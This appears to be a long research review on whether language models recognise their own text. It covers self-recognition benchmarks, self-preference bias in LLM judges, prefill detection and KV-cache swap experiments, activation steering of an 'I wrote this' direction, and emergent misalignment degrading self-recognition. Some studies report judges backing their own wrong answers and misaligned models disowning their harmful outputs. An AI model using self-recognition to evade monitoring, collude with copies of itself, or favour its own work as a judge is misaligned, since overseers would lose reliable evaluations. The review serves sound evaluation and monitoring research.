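| 40% | 20% | 76% | 60% | 25% |

All ten real models had F1 scores below 30%, so none was as good as the model in the third row. Some could have been as good as the one in the fourth, which has a modest ability to recognize its own text. However, a model gets an F1 of 18% by claiming every text as its own, so the 10% that Bai and colleagues use as the chance level is too low for models that often say yes.

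The yes-rates are more informative. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said yes, which gives them an accuracy near 90% but doesn't show whether they could have told the texts apart. GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts, regardless of source. Gemini was the only model that mostly said yes to the long texts, so it must be the model with the lowest accuracy, 11.4%. By the formula, even if Gemini claimed all of its own texts, it also claimed 98% of the others. Its balanced accuracy was at most 51%, so the conclusion of Bai and colleagues holds in this case.

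The lower average for long texts is also only weak evidence that long texts are harder to recognize. Gemini answered no for most of the short texts, and the change in its answers on long texts could account for up to four-fifths of the drop.

The naming task doesn't have the 90% problem, because each model on the list wrote equally many texts. But a model that always answers "GPT-4.1" is right exactly 10% of the time, so a model that gives nearly all its guesses to a few names will score close to chance, whatever else it has noticed. Some models were also confused about the names. GPT-5 at times dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet, and GLM called itself Claude in half of its answers to "Who are you?" In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. This resembles what Davidson and colleagues found, except that here the models' judgement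 of quality also involved reputation.

### How much is left when quality is equal?

St. Amand and colleagues tried to explain the contradictory results by varying the test. They used 21 models and 250 prompts, which covered summaries, open-ended conversation, safety-related questions and programming. They presented texts in pairs and one at a time. For single texts, they told the model that half were its own and scored the answers so that always saying yes or always saying no would give 50%.

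St. Amand and colleagues found that models did both their best and their worst when asked to pick their own text from a pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked correctly about 80% of the time or more on all four kinds of prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell well below 50% on several. With single texts, most models were close to 50%. A pair gives the model more text and lets it compare styles, but it also lets the model pick the better text and claim it as its own.

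To measure the second effect, St. Amand and colleagues used scores from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. A model's accuracy in paired tests rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points it scored above its rival. When the scores were equal, the average accuracy was 60%. A typical model would therefore be right 75% of the time against a rival 100 points below it and 45% of the time against one 100 points above it, even though its ability to recognize its own text was the same. This could explain why GPT-4 seemed able to recognize its own text in 2024 and Llama 2 did not.

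The 60% average also suggests that quality isn't the whole explanation. Here are the estimated accuracies against a rival with the same Arena score:

| Model | Pairs | Single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of all models | 59.9% | 54.0% |

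When shown pairs of texts, 17 of the 23 models (counting some twice, with and without written reasoning) had estimates clearly above 50%. These estimates are probably the best evidence that some models recognize their own text. But Arena scores average over all sorts of questions, so two models with the same score can still differ in quality on summaries or code. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for text length.

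In another variation, which matters for monitoring, they placed the texts in the conversation as the assistant's own earlier replies instead of quoting them in the user's message. When both texts in a pair appeared this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at equal Arena scores rose from 54% to 69%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 72% to 79%. The average over all the models tested this way was still about 60%. When models were asked whether they had really written a single reply placed this way, average accuracy was just 51.6%, and no model was more than 5 points from chance.

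### Longer code looks like a model's own

Length can mislead a model in the same way as quality. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short Python problems and then try to identify their own solutions. GPT-5 chose correctly 81.9% of the time when shown its own solution next to one by Grok 4 Fast. Always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time, so GPT-5's score is not good evidence of self-recognition.

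Over 14 combinations of models, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how often its own solution was the longer one was 0.93. Claude Haiku was right 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, which writes terse code, and 31.5% of the time against GPT-5, which documents its code heavily. DeepSeek was below chance against every opponent. (Ackerman and Panickssery had earlier found that a small Llama 3 model lost most of its ability to tell its text from other models' when the texts were equally long.)

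Barkhordar and Thapa then stripped out the comments, documentation and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names, without changing what the programs did. GPT-5's accuracy at telling its own code from Grok's fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. A simple classifier trained on examples still got 93.9% of the same pairs right, so the stripped code contained plenty of evidence about its author that GPT-5 did not use when asked.

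Models can also be wrong about an author's style. Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex two solutions, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by a small Gemini model, and asked which one Opus had written. It was right 7.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the model evidently saw the difference between the solutions but matched them to the wrong authors. It usually attributed the documented solution to Claude, although Opus 4.6 documented only 7 out of 257. The same guess would have been sensible for Claude Haiku 4.5, which documented 98% of its solutions. A model asked about its own work could make the same mistake if its beliefs about its style came from an older version.

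Small design mistakes can also produce high scores. In an early version of this experiment, the prompt listed the two authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most models scored between 86% and 99% by following that order.

Barkhordar and Thapa showed models one solution at a time and reported balanced accuracy, which avoids the problem in the earlier yes-or-no test. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for all five models on three sets of problems, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best result was Grok's on data-analysis problems, where it claimed 89% of its own solutions but also 72% of the others. Most of these models were small or fast versions, and the solutions to the main set of problems averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so a larger model might do better on longer programs.

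### People are easier rivals than other models

The same model can seem very good at recognizing its own text or fail at it, depending on whose text it is compared with. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026), who co-authored the earlier work on how surprising models find their own text, had Llama 3.1 70B read one-sentence news summaries and judge whether it had written them. On average, the model claimed its own summaries with a probability between 0.85 and 0.88, and human-written ones with a probability close to zero. If those were the only two sources, its self-recognition would be almost perfect.

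But the model was about equally confident that it had written its own base model's summaries and other summaries in the style of an AI assistant. G. suggests that the model took these for something it could have written. The panel had only about 30 summaries of each kind, but the contrast is large. The model's answers seem to depend on whether a text sounds like an assistant. The same model usually claimed summaries it had written in the role of a librarian (0.89), but almost never those it had written as a pirate (0.05).

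Comparisons with human text and with other chatbots' text therefore test different abilities. Recognizing assistant-like text may be enough to bias a judge that compares a chatbot's answers with human ones, but the judge would need to make finer distinctions to single out its own answers among those of several chatbots.

### Some models won't claim anything

GPT-5 never claimed to have written any of the 1,668 solutions in the coding experiment. In 5% to 10% of cases it declined to answer, usually explaining that it couldn't know whether it had written the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed at most 6% of solutions, whereas Grok and Gemini claimed between 58% and 97%. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5's reasoning included the thought that it shouldn't claim authorship without certainty. Bai and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately trained some commercial models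 to suppress self-recognition, to keep them from seeming self-conscious. The experiments don't confirm this, and general training against unfounded claims could have the same effect.

A model that rarely claims text as its own could still be able to recognize it. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.04 for each of its own texts and 0.01 for any other text. It will almost always answer no, so its balanced accuracy will be about 50%. But if a researcher ranks the texts by those probabilities, all of the model's own texts will rank above the others, giving an AUROC of 1. This method requires access to the model's probabilities.

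Asking a model which of two texts is its own also gets around its reluctance to claim text, because it has to pick one. GPT-5 did no better than chance when its solutions were paired with those of Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also contained documentation. So it probably had little ability to recognize the single solutions it refused to claim, at least for short programs. But in pairs, the preference for longer and better texts can affect the model's choice. A convincing experiment would need to use both formats and match the texts for length and quality.

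### What can the newest models do?

All the direct tests described here used models from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence about the latest models comes from Desai and colleagues, who asked models who wrote a text but not whether they had written it themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 was almost perfect at naming the company behind prose from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 97.8% of these texts and Gemini 4 Argon for 97.5%, with no list of candidates to choose from.

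That is very different from the 10% or 11% that models achieved in 2025. This is partly because naming one of three large companies is easier than naming the exact model. The prompt also required the models to list their evidence. But the newer models identified real features of each company's style, for example that Claude puts spaces around its dashes and that Gemini invents named sources in news articles.

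Other current models did much worse. GPT-6.1 Sol named the right company for 58.8% of the same texts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 28.7%, and both mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic. Because Sol answered OpenAI so often, a high score on OpenAI's texts would mean little, as with the models that said yes to everything.

Even the best models had trouble naming exact versions. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half the texts from three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts from 24 models released in 2026. A likely reason is that a model learns about styles from its training data, most of which is older than the model. That data would contain many labelled examples of its predecessors' writing and hardly any of its own.

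If Opus 5.5 attributes an opinion piece to Anthropic and knows that it is itself a Claude model, it can infer that the author was probably itself or a closely related model. That might be enough for it to favour the text or judge its author leniently. The same inference would also lead to false claims of authorship, because Kimi K3's writing passes for Claude's, and so does that of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. The three strongest models in the study attributed at least 89% of GLM-5.3's texts to Claude. To show that Opus 5.5 can recognize its own writing in particular, an experiment would have to mix its texts with similar ones by Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3 and count how often it claims each.

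## What happens inside a model when it reads its own text?

A model's answer to "Did you write this?" depends both on whether it can recognize its own text and on how readily it claims authorship. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities and internal computations can check, without asking the model, whether it responds differently to its own text. G. and Lindsey did this with open models and found that a post-trained model becomes more certain about the next word when the text so far is its own.

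### Models are more certain after their own words

Likelihood detectors rely on how surprising each token is. The entropy of a model's next-token prediction doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, so it reflects the state that the earlier text has put the model in. G. and Lindsey had models answer 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work and how to make a good cup of coffee. Across model families and sizes, a model's entropy was three to four times as high on text from other sources as on its own answers.

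Part of that gap could come from the texts themselves, since some are easy for any model to continue. In another experiment, which controlled for this, five models each read text by all five. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own output, which is good evidence of implicit self-recognition. If one model's text had simply been more predictable, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that text.

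Entropy drops mainly in the assistant's turns, and it drops most when the model speaks as its default assistant rather than as a character assigned by its instructions. This fits G.'s finding that Llama 3.1 70B identified summaries as its own when it had written them as a librarian, but not when it had written them as a pirate.

Lower entropy might still reflect familiarity more than authorship. Post-training makes a model confident about continuing a certain kind of reply, and its own replies are the clearest examples of that kind. A very good imitation by another model might also lower its entropy.

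### When in training does this appear?

The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of its open model OLMo-3 from successive stages of training, which makes the model useful for answering this question. If models learn to recognize their own text because it helps them build on their earlier words, that ability should depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is trained on its own answers.

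But G. and Lindsey found that two earlier stages were enough to produce some of the effect: supervised fine-tuning, the method used for instruction tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference alignment. Both use a fixed collection of responses, so the model doesn't train on text it has just generated.

G. and Lindsey find this surprising and offer a tentative explanation. Post-training makes the model more confident about text in the assistant's format, so its replies contain more unsurprising tokens. Those tokens make the model more confident about what follows, through a mechanism already present in the base model. A small initial gain in confidence could therefore grow as the reply gets longer, without training that rewards self-recognition. G. and Lindsey leave open whether reinforcement learning would add a different kind of recognition.

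### How surprise affects certainty

To study this mechanism, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added a single token and measured how much the model's entropy changed. They repeated this with 20 different tokens for each context, from the most likely to much less likely ones. The contexts were 20 chat prompts and 50 passages from the web, and the model was Llama 3.1 70B. They also tested its base version on the web passages.

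If H is the entropy before the new token, S is the surprise of that token and H′ is the entropy after it, the results roughly follow a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, the relative excess surprise is multiplied by a sensitivity, a, which was similar in all three conditions. The constant β is the relative change in entropy after a token with exactly the expected surprise. It was close to zero for web text in both versions of the model and strongly negative in chats.

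As an example, take the entropy of 1.21 nats after "So long and thanks for", and suppose that a is 0.2 and that β is 0 on a web page and −0.3 in a chat. (These values of a and β are invented.)

| Next token | Relative excess surprise | New entropy, web page | New entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | −0.32 | 1.14 | 0.77 |
| A token as surprising as expected | 0 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| "that" | +1.08 | 1.48 | 1.11 |

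On the web page, the model becomes less certain after the unlikely word "that" and slightly more certain after "all". In the chat, it becomes more certain in all three cases, but the increase is much smaller after "that". Text by another author usually contains more unlikely words, so the model stays less certain while reading it. The chat measurements were all taken at the start of the assistant's reply, so entropy would not necessarily keep falling by 30% with every token.

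The formula describes a pattern but doesn't explain its cause, so G. and Lindsey examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They found that the activations track how surprising the latest token was. When they added the activation pattern typical of a surprising token, without changing the text, the model became less certain about what came next. Adding the pattern typical of an unsurprising token made it more certain. This technique, called steering, can show that an internal pattern affects what a model does.

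A model's activations can contain information that has little effect on its output. For example, they contain a record of the model's own entropy, but when G. and Lindsey steered that record across a range of 0.93 nats, the actual entropy in chats changed by only 0.04. This is a reason for caution about experiments such as *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which trains a simple classifier on a model's averaged activations to separate human text from machine text. A successful classifier shows that the activations contain information about the author, but the model might not use it.

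### Choosing a topic before the first word

A post-trained model has some certainty about its reply before it starts writing. G. and Lindsey gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama eight vague requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and collected 50 replies to each. The post-trained version's replies covered fewer topics than the base version's in all eight cases, and its most common topic came up more often.

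A prefill can disrupt that choice. When the researchers began the reply to the food request with "Haggis is", the post-trained model was less certain over roughly the next 300 tokens than when the user had asked about haggis. This happened with all eight topics. The model had written the opening words itself in reply to the more specific request, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the difference. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it hadn't already chosen a topic and the opening narrowed its options.

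### How a model reports a prefill

G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could report a prefill. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. It had to answer the user's question, check its answer for signs of a prefill, and then say whether there was one.

G. and Lindsey suspected that the model was comparing the reply with what it had intended to write about. "Intention" here means information that the model computes while reading the user's request and that influences the topic of its reply. This information stays in the KV cache, where researchers can replace it. To test their suspicion, they replaced the cached information for the user's message with that from a different request and left the reply unchanged.

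When a user asks for any food and the model chooses to write about pizza, it correctly reports that there was no prefill. If the researchers then swap in the stored results from a request to describe haggis, the model wrongly reports a prefill. They could produce such false alarms with all eight topics, although the timing of the swap mattered for some.

The swap could also hide a real prefill. For example, if the user asks for any food and the researchers begin the reply with "Haggis is", the model reports a prefill, but it stops doing so once its stored results come from the request about haggis. G. and Lindsey tested this on the five topics for which short prefills reliably triggered a report. The swap lowered the probability the model gave to the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four topics.

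Both kinds of swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

Surprise apparently plays no part in that comparison. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into the part along the model's surprise and entropy patterns and the rest. The surprise and entropy part alone didn't change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. So one mechanism can make the model less certain after a prefill while another produces its report of the prefill. This may be one reason models that react to their own text often fail to identify it when asked.

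The model's explanations of its verdicts may also be unreliable. In one example, it correctly reported a prefill in an answer about colours, and explained that a phrase seemed "slightly more elaborate" than its usual language. But in the swap experiments, the verdict changed while the wording of the answer stayed the same, so style can't have caused that change.

These findings may have a simpler explanation. The stored results for the user's message contain the question as well as any plan for answering it. After the swap, the model may in effect be reading a request to describe haggis and detecting that an essay about pizza doesn't answer it. To rule this out, an experiment would have to change the plan without changing the question.

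### Planting an intention in Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually replied that it had been an accident.

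Lindsey next tried to make the model accept the word as its own. He recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result was a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept of bread. He then repeated the experiment, adding this vector to the model's activations as it read the sentence before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now responded that "bread" was intentional and gave a made-up reason for using the word.

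Lindsey tested 50 combinations of sentences and words, with two controls. The first added the concept of a random word instead, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The matching concept reduced the denials more. The second added the matching concept only after the forced reply, while the model was reading the follow-up question, and this had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on what its activations had contained before the forced reply. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the added vector was interfering with its reading.

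Several Claude models showed the effect, and it was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In Opus 4.1, the vector had the largest effect when added at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. In a related test, the model had to detect and name a concept that Lindsey had added to its activations, and it did best when the concept was added about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that models probably use different mechanisms for different kinds of introspection. He also stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that adding vectors creates conditions that never occur in normal use.

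The test of naming an added concept has had mixed results on open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main finding with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the probabilities of its answers to find signals that can be missing from its written answers. But *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that in open models an added vector may just distort the output until the model answers yes. Lindsey had tested for this in Opus 4.1 by asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the vectors didn't make it answer yes more often. These disputes don't directly concern the forced-word experiment, but they are a reason not to assume its results apply to other companies' models.

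### A direction for "I wrote this"

In prefill experiments, the text appears in the model's own turn, and the model may have an earlier intention to compare it with. When a model reads a summary in the user's message, it has no such intention stored, so it needs other evidence to judge whether it wrote the summary. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, studied the second case in a small Llama 3 model.

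The researchers showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. They then counted how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the corresponding human text. Guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
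| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents and online posts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model was clearly above chance on every kind of text except the Wikipedia answers. The base model was at chance on all of them. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model learns what its own writing is like during post-training. A base model isn't trained to answer questions, so its failure is weak evidence by itself. But in tests that paired its summaries with shorter human ones, the base model's answers did depend on length. It labeled the longer summaries as someone else's, while the chat model correctly labeled them as its own.

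Perplexity would have been a much better clue than whatever the chat model used. The model's own continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, but its choices were almost unrelated to the difference in perplexity. G. and Lindsey think their two mechanisms may explain this. The entropy reaction is closely related to perplexity, but explicit reports seem to rely on something else.

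Ackerman and Panickssery selected 290 pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by the model, whose authorship the model had judged correctly. They subtracted the model's average activations for the human texts from those for its own texts, then removed components related to the wording of the answer. When they steered the model along the resulting direction near its middle layers, at suitable strengths, they could make it claim or deny every text, regardless of who had written it.

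Steering toward self-authorship had no effect on an unrelated task about recognizing names, so the direction doesn't simply make the model say yes. But it affects more than claims of authorship. With steering, the model claimed to have written a news report about election lawsuits and also to be Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot made by Tesla.

Steering can force a behaviour that a model would normally produce in some other way, so Ackerman and Panickssery also removed the direction from the model's activations as it answered. The share of texts it claimed to have written fell from about 50% to under 30%, whether or not it had written them. The direction therefore seems to affect the model's willingness to claim text more than its ability to recognize its own. When they instead removed the direction from the activations for the texts themselves, the model became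 less confident in the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, compared with the roughly 50% expected if removal had no effect.

Adding the direction to a text had a much stronger effect. The researchers "coloured" a passage by adding the direction to the activations for each of its words, but not to those for the final answer. The model then tended to claim the coloured passage as its own. This happened even when it had to choose between two passages, so colouring must have changed how the model processed the text.

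The passages that activate the direction most strongly are cheerful and conversational, and those that activate it least are rude, unpleasant or technical. The chat model's text activates the direction more than human text does in both the chat model and the base model. The activation predicts the answer only in the chat model, and only weakly, with a correlation of around 0.1. Post-training seems to have taught the chat model to treat a friendly assistant's style as its own. If so, the model should have trouble telling its text from another friendly assistant's, and it did once the texts were equally long.

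### Harmful training can disrupt self-recognition

If self-recognition depends on the assistant's character, changing that character might disrupt it. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B by training them on insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice or unpopular tastes in art. When the models then had to pick their own news summary from a pair, their accuracy fell to about 50% in every case except the Seed model trained on unpopular tastes.

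Most of the retrained models also gave confused answers to "Who are you?" GPT-4.1 still named itself correctly after training on insecure code, but its self-recognition also declined. General damage doesn't fully explain the decline, because training on bad medical advice made Qwen better at counting words while reducing its self-recognition to near chance. But a model's choice between two summaries also depends on which one it prefers, and the harmful training may have changed its preferences.

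Tagade and colleagues also tested whether disrupting self-recognition makes misalignment worse. They showed models 2,000 pairs of summaries and trained them to pick one at random as their own. Adding this training before or after the harmful training made Qwen and Seed more misaligned than the harmful training alone did. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the versions of GPT-4.1 that had received both kinds of training, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect in that model. Training a model to answer some unrelated question at random might do similar damage, so the result doesn't establish that self-recognition itself protects a model.

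Training models to identify their own summaries correctly had the opposite effect. Doing this before the harmful training reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment on all four measures, which training on correct advice or general knowledge did not. Doing it afterwards worked about as well as those alternatives on GPT-4.1 and was the least effective on Qwen. Teaching self-recognition therefore seems to be mainly preventive.

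Other misaligned models still choose consistently which text is theirs, but they can be wrong. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different harmful dataset. They showed each version one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The version trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The versions trained on security and legal advice behaved similarly.

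The versions trained on financial, medical and extreme sports advice did the reverse, labeling 88% to 99% of their harmful answers as their own but doing no better than chance on their harmless ones. Weckauff and colleagues found a less pronounced version of the same split in Llama 3.1 70B.

The test always paired a harmful answer with a harmless one, whichever of the two the model had written. A model could therefore score 97% on its harmless answers and 14% on its harmful ones by almost always choosing the harmless answer, without recognizing its own writing. The experiment measures what kind of assistant the model describes itself as. That description can be badly wrong, since the version trained on insecure code did not identify most of the harmful answers it had given as its own.

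### Newer models and longer conversations

The evidence about internal mechanisms comes mostly from older open models answering simple questions. G. and Lindsey ran some of their experiments only on Llama 3.1 70B, and all the models they compared were well behind the best available. They didn't study agents, which constantly switch between their own words and text from files, web pages and other programs, so it is unclear whether a model's certainty would rise and fall with each switch.

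Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models but could observe only their behaviour. They found everyday questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's turn. They measured whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether it could say afterwards that someone had inserted the text.

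Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never wrongly denied writing its own text. More explicit prompting raised its detection rate for planted reasoning to as much as 95%. Across models and conditions, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). Rewriting the planted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it.

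This resembles the separation between reaction and report in Llama, but a model can resist an opening without recognizing who wrote it. A model with a strong preference for indie games might return to them no matter who wrote the opening.

Results on longer transcripts varied by model and type of transcript. Opus 4.5 was good at recognizing its own transcripts when they showed an agent fixing software bugs, but was close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the apparent skill came from accidental clues. The testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence about the author. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to say they had written a transcript if the agent had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every bug-fixing transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

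Wang and colleagues then ran a more controlled test, replacing some of the assistant's turns in existing conversations. Opus 4.6 was best at telling the replaced turns from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.80. The originals came from older public datasets, not from Opus, so the test measures how well a model notices a turn that doesn't belong, which it can more easily do without knowing its own style. When the researchers only asked models to continue the altered conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replacements, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

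## Do models overrate their own work, or is their work better?

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or it may write the best answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but most of that figure was deserved, because the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers highest overall. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing ones, yet it still placed its answers slightly higher than the other judges placed them.

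A raw win rate depends both on how good a model's answers are and on how fairly the model judges them, so it can't show bias. To separate the two, researchers need evidence of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as an answer key, human ratings or other models' ratings.

### Deserved and undeserved votes

The separation is easiest on tasks with an answer key. Suppose two judges each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is right each time. Both judges are right on 80 questions, and both vote for themselves 85 times:

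| Judge | Votes for its 80 right answers | Votes for its 20 wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| B | 70 | 15 | 85 |

Subtracting the 80 deserved wins from the 85 votes gives a bias of 5 points for both judges. But A backs only 25% of its wrong answers, while B backs 75% of them. B's score hides this because B also rejects some of its own right answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the relationship as

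bias = (1 − accuracy) × h − accuracy × (1 − r)

where h is the share of its wrong answers that a judge backs and r is the share of its right answers that it backs. For B this is 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.05. Harmful self-preference means favouring one's own output when it is the worse one, so h is the number to measure.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference in eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each model judged its own answers against those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU general knowledge test, and short Python exercises that a program could check by running the code. The judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory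 verdicts counted as ties.

For pairs with exactly one right answer, Chen and colleagues calculated two figures. Legitimate self-preference is the share of a judge's votes for itself that were correct. Harmful self-preference is the share of its wrong answers that it chose over the opponent's right answer. Here are the results for a small judge and a large one, with the overall rate at which each picked its own answer:

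| Judge and task | Picked its own answer | Share of those picks that were correct | Backed its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 22.9% | 61.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 7.7% | 48.5% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, code | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

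(The first column covers all questions, and the other two cover only pairs with exactly one right answer.)

The large Qwen model's maths results are compatible, because a model that is rarely wrong can be right most of the times it picks its own answer and still pick most of its wrong answers. Suppose a model's answer is right in 190 pairs out of 200, and it picks its own answer in 185 of those pairs and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. Then 96% of its picks of its own answer are correct, but it also picks 80% of its wrong answers.

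Chen and colleagues concluded that strong models prefer their own answers mostly for good reason. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across three tasks. But on maths and MMLU, stronger models were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong, so better models may not automatically be fairer judges.

The 86.2% figure, however, is an average over the seven opponents. Qwen's harmful self-preference was 100% against five of them but only about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A weak model rarely solves a problem that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong, so some of the perfect scores probably depend on a handful of questions. On MMLU, Qwen chose its own wrong answer every time against the one-billion-parameter Llama model and 20.7% of the time against GPT-4o. If Qwen simply favored its own answers, the opponent shouldn't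 matter that much, so it was probably also responding to how convincing the opponent's answer looked.

### Would the judge back anyone's wrong answer?

Measuring harmful self-preference this way has a more basic problem. It uses only questions that the judge answered wrongly, which tend to be the ones that are hard for it. A judge that can't tell which answer is right might pick at random. It would then choose its own wrong answer half the time, so its harmful self-preference would be 50% even though it had no bias.

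Roytburg and colleagues designed a control to test whether a judge model picks its own wrong answers because it wrote them. They keep the question and the opponent's better answer, but replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, its original choices weren't due to authorship.

Let s(A, B) be the probability that the judge votes for answer A over answer B, averaged over both orders. For each question, the researchers take the judge's own answer J, the opponent's better answer R, and another model's answer K that is also worse than R. The excess preference is

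Δ = s(J, R) − s(K, R)

If several other models gave worse answers, the researchers average over them. They then average Δ over all the questions and use a paired t-test to check whether the result is above zero:

t = mean of Δ / (standard deviation of Δ / √n)

where n is the number of questions. Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Question | Probability of backing its own wrong answer | Probability of backing others' wrong answers | Δ |
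|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Without the control, this judge seems to have a harmful self-preference of 65%. The control reduces that to an excess of 10 points, which could easily be chance with only four questions (t ≈ 1.2).

On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than the 42.7% it gave the control, other models' wrong answers. About 69% of its apparent self-preference (42.7 out of 62.0) would therefore have been there whichever model had written the answer.

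The control also helps explain why the opponent mattered so much in the earlier experiment. When the opponent was the one-billion-parameter Llama model, Qwen's preference for its own wrong answers over Llama's right ones was 99.6%, but its preference for other models' wrong answers was also high, at about 87%. Qwen usually favoured a wrong answer over the small model's right one, even when another model had written the wrong answer.

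Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. Across 37,448 pairs of answers, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. They attribute this share to judges being unsure on hard questions. In support, they found that a judge's uncertainty was similar whether one of the answers was its own or another model's (correlation 0.85). But a judge that assigns 87% probability to another model's wrong answer is confident and mistaken, so uncertainty doesn't describe every case.

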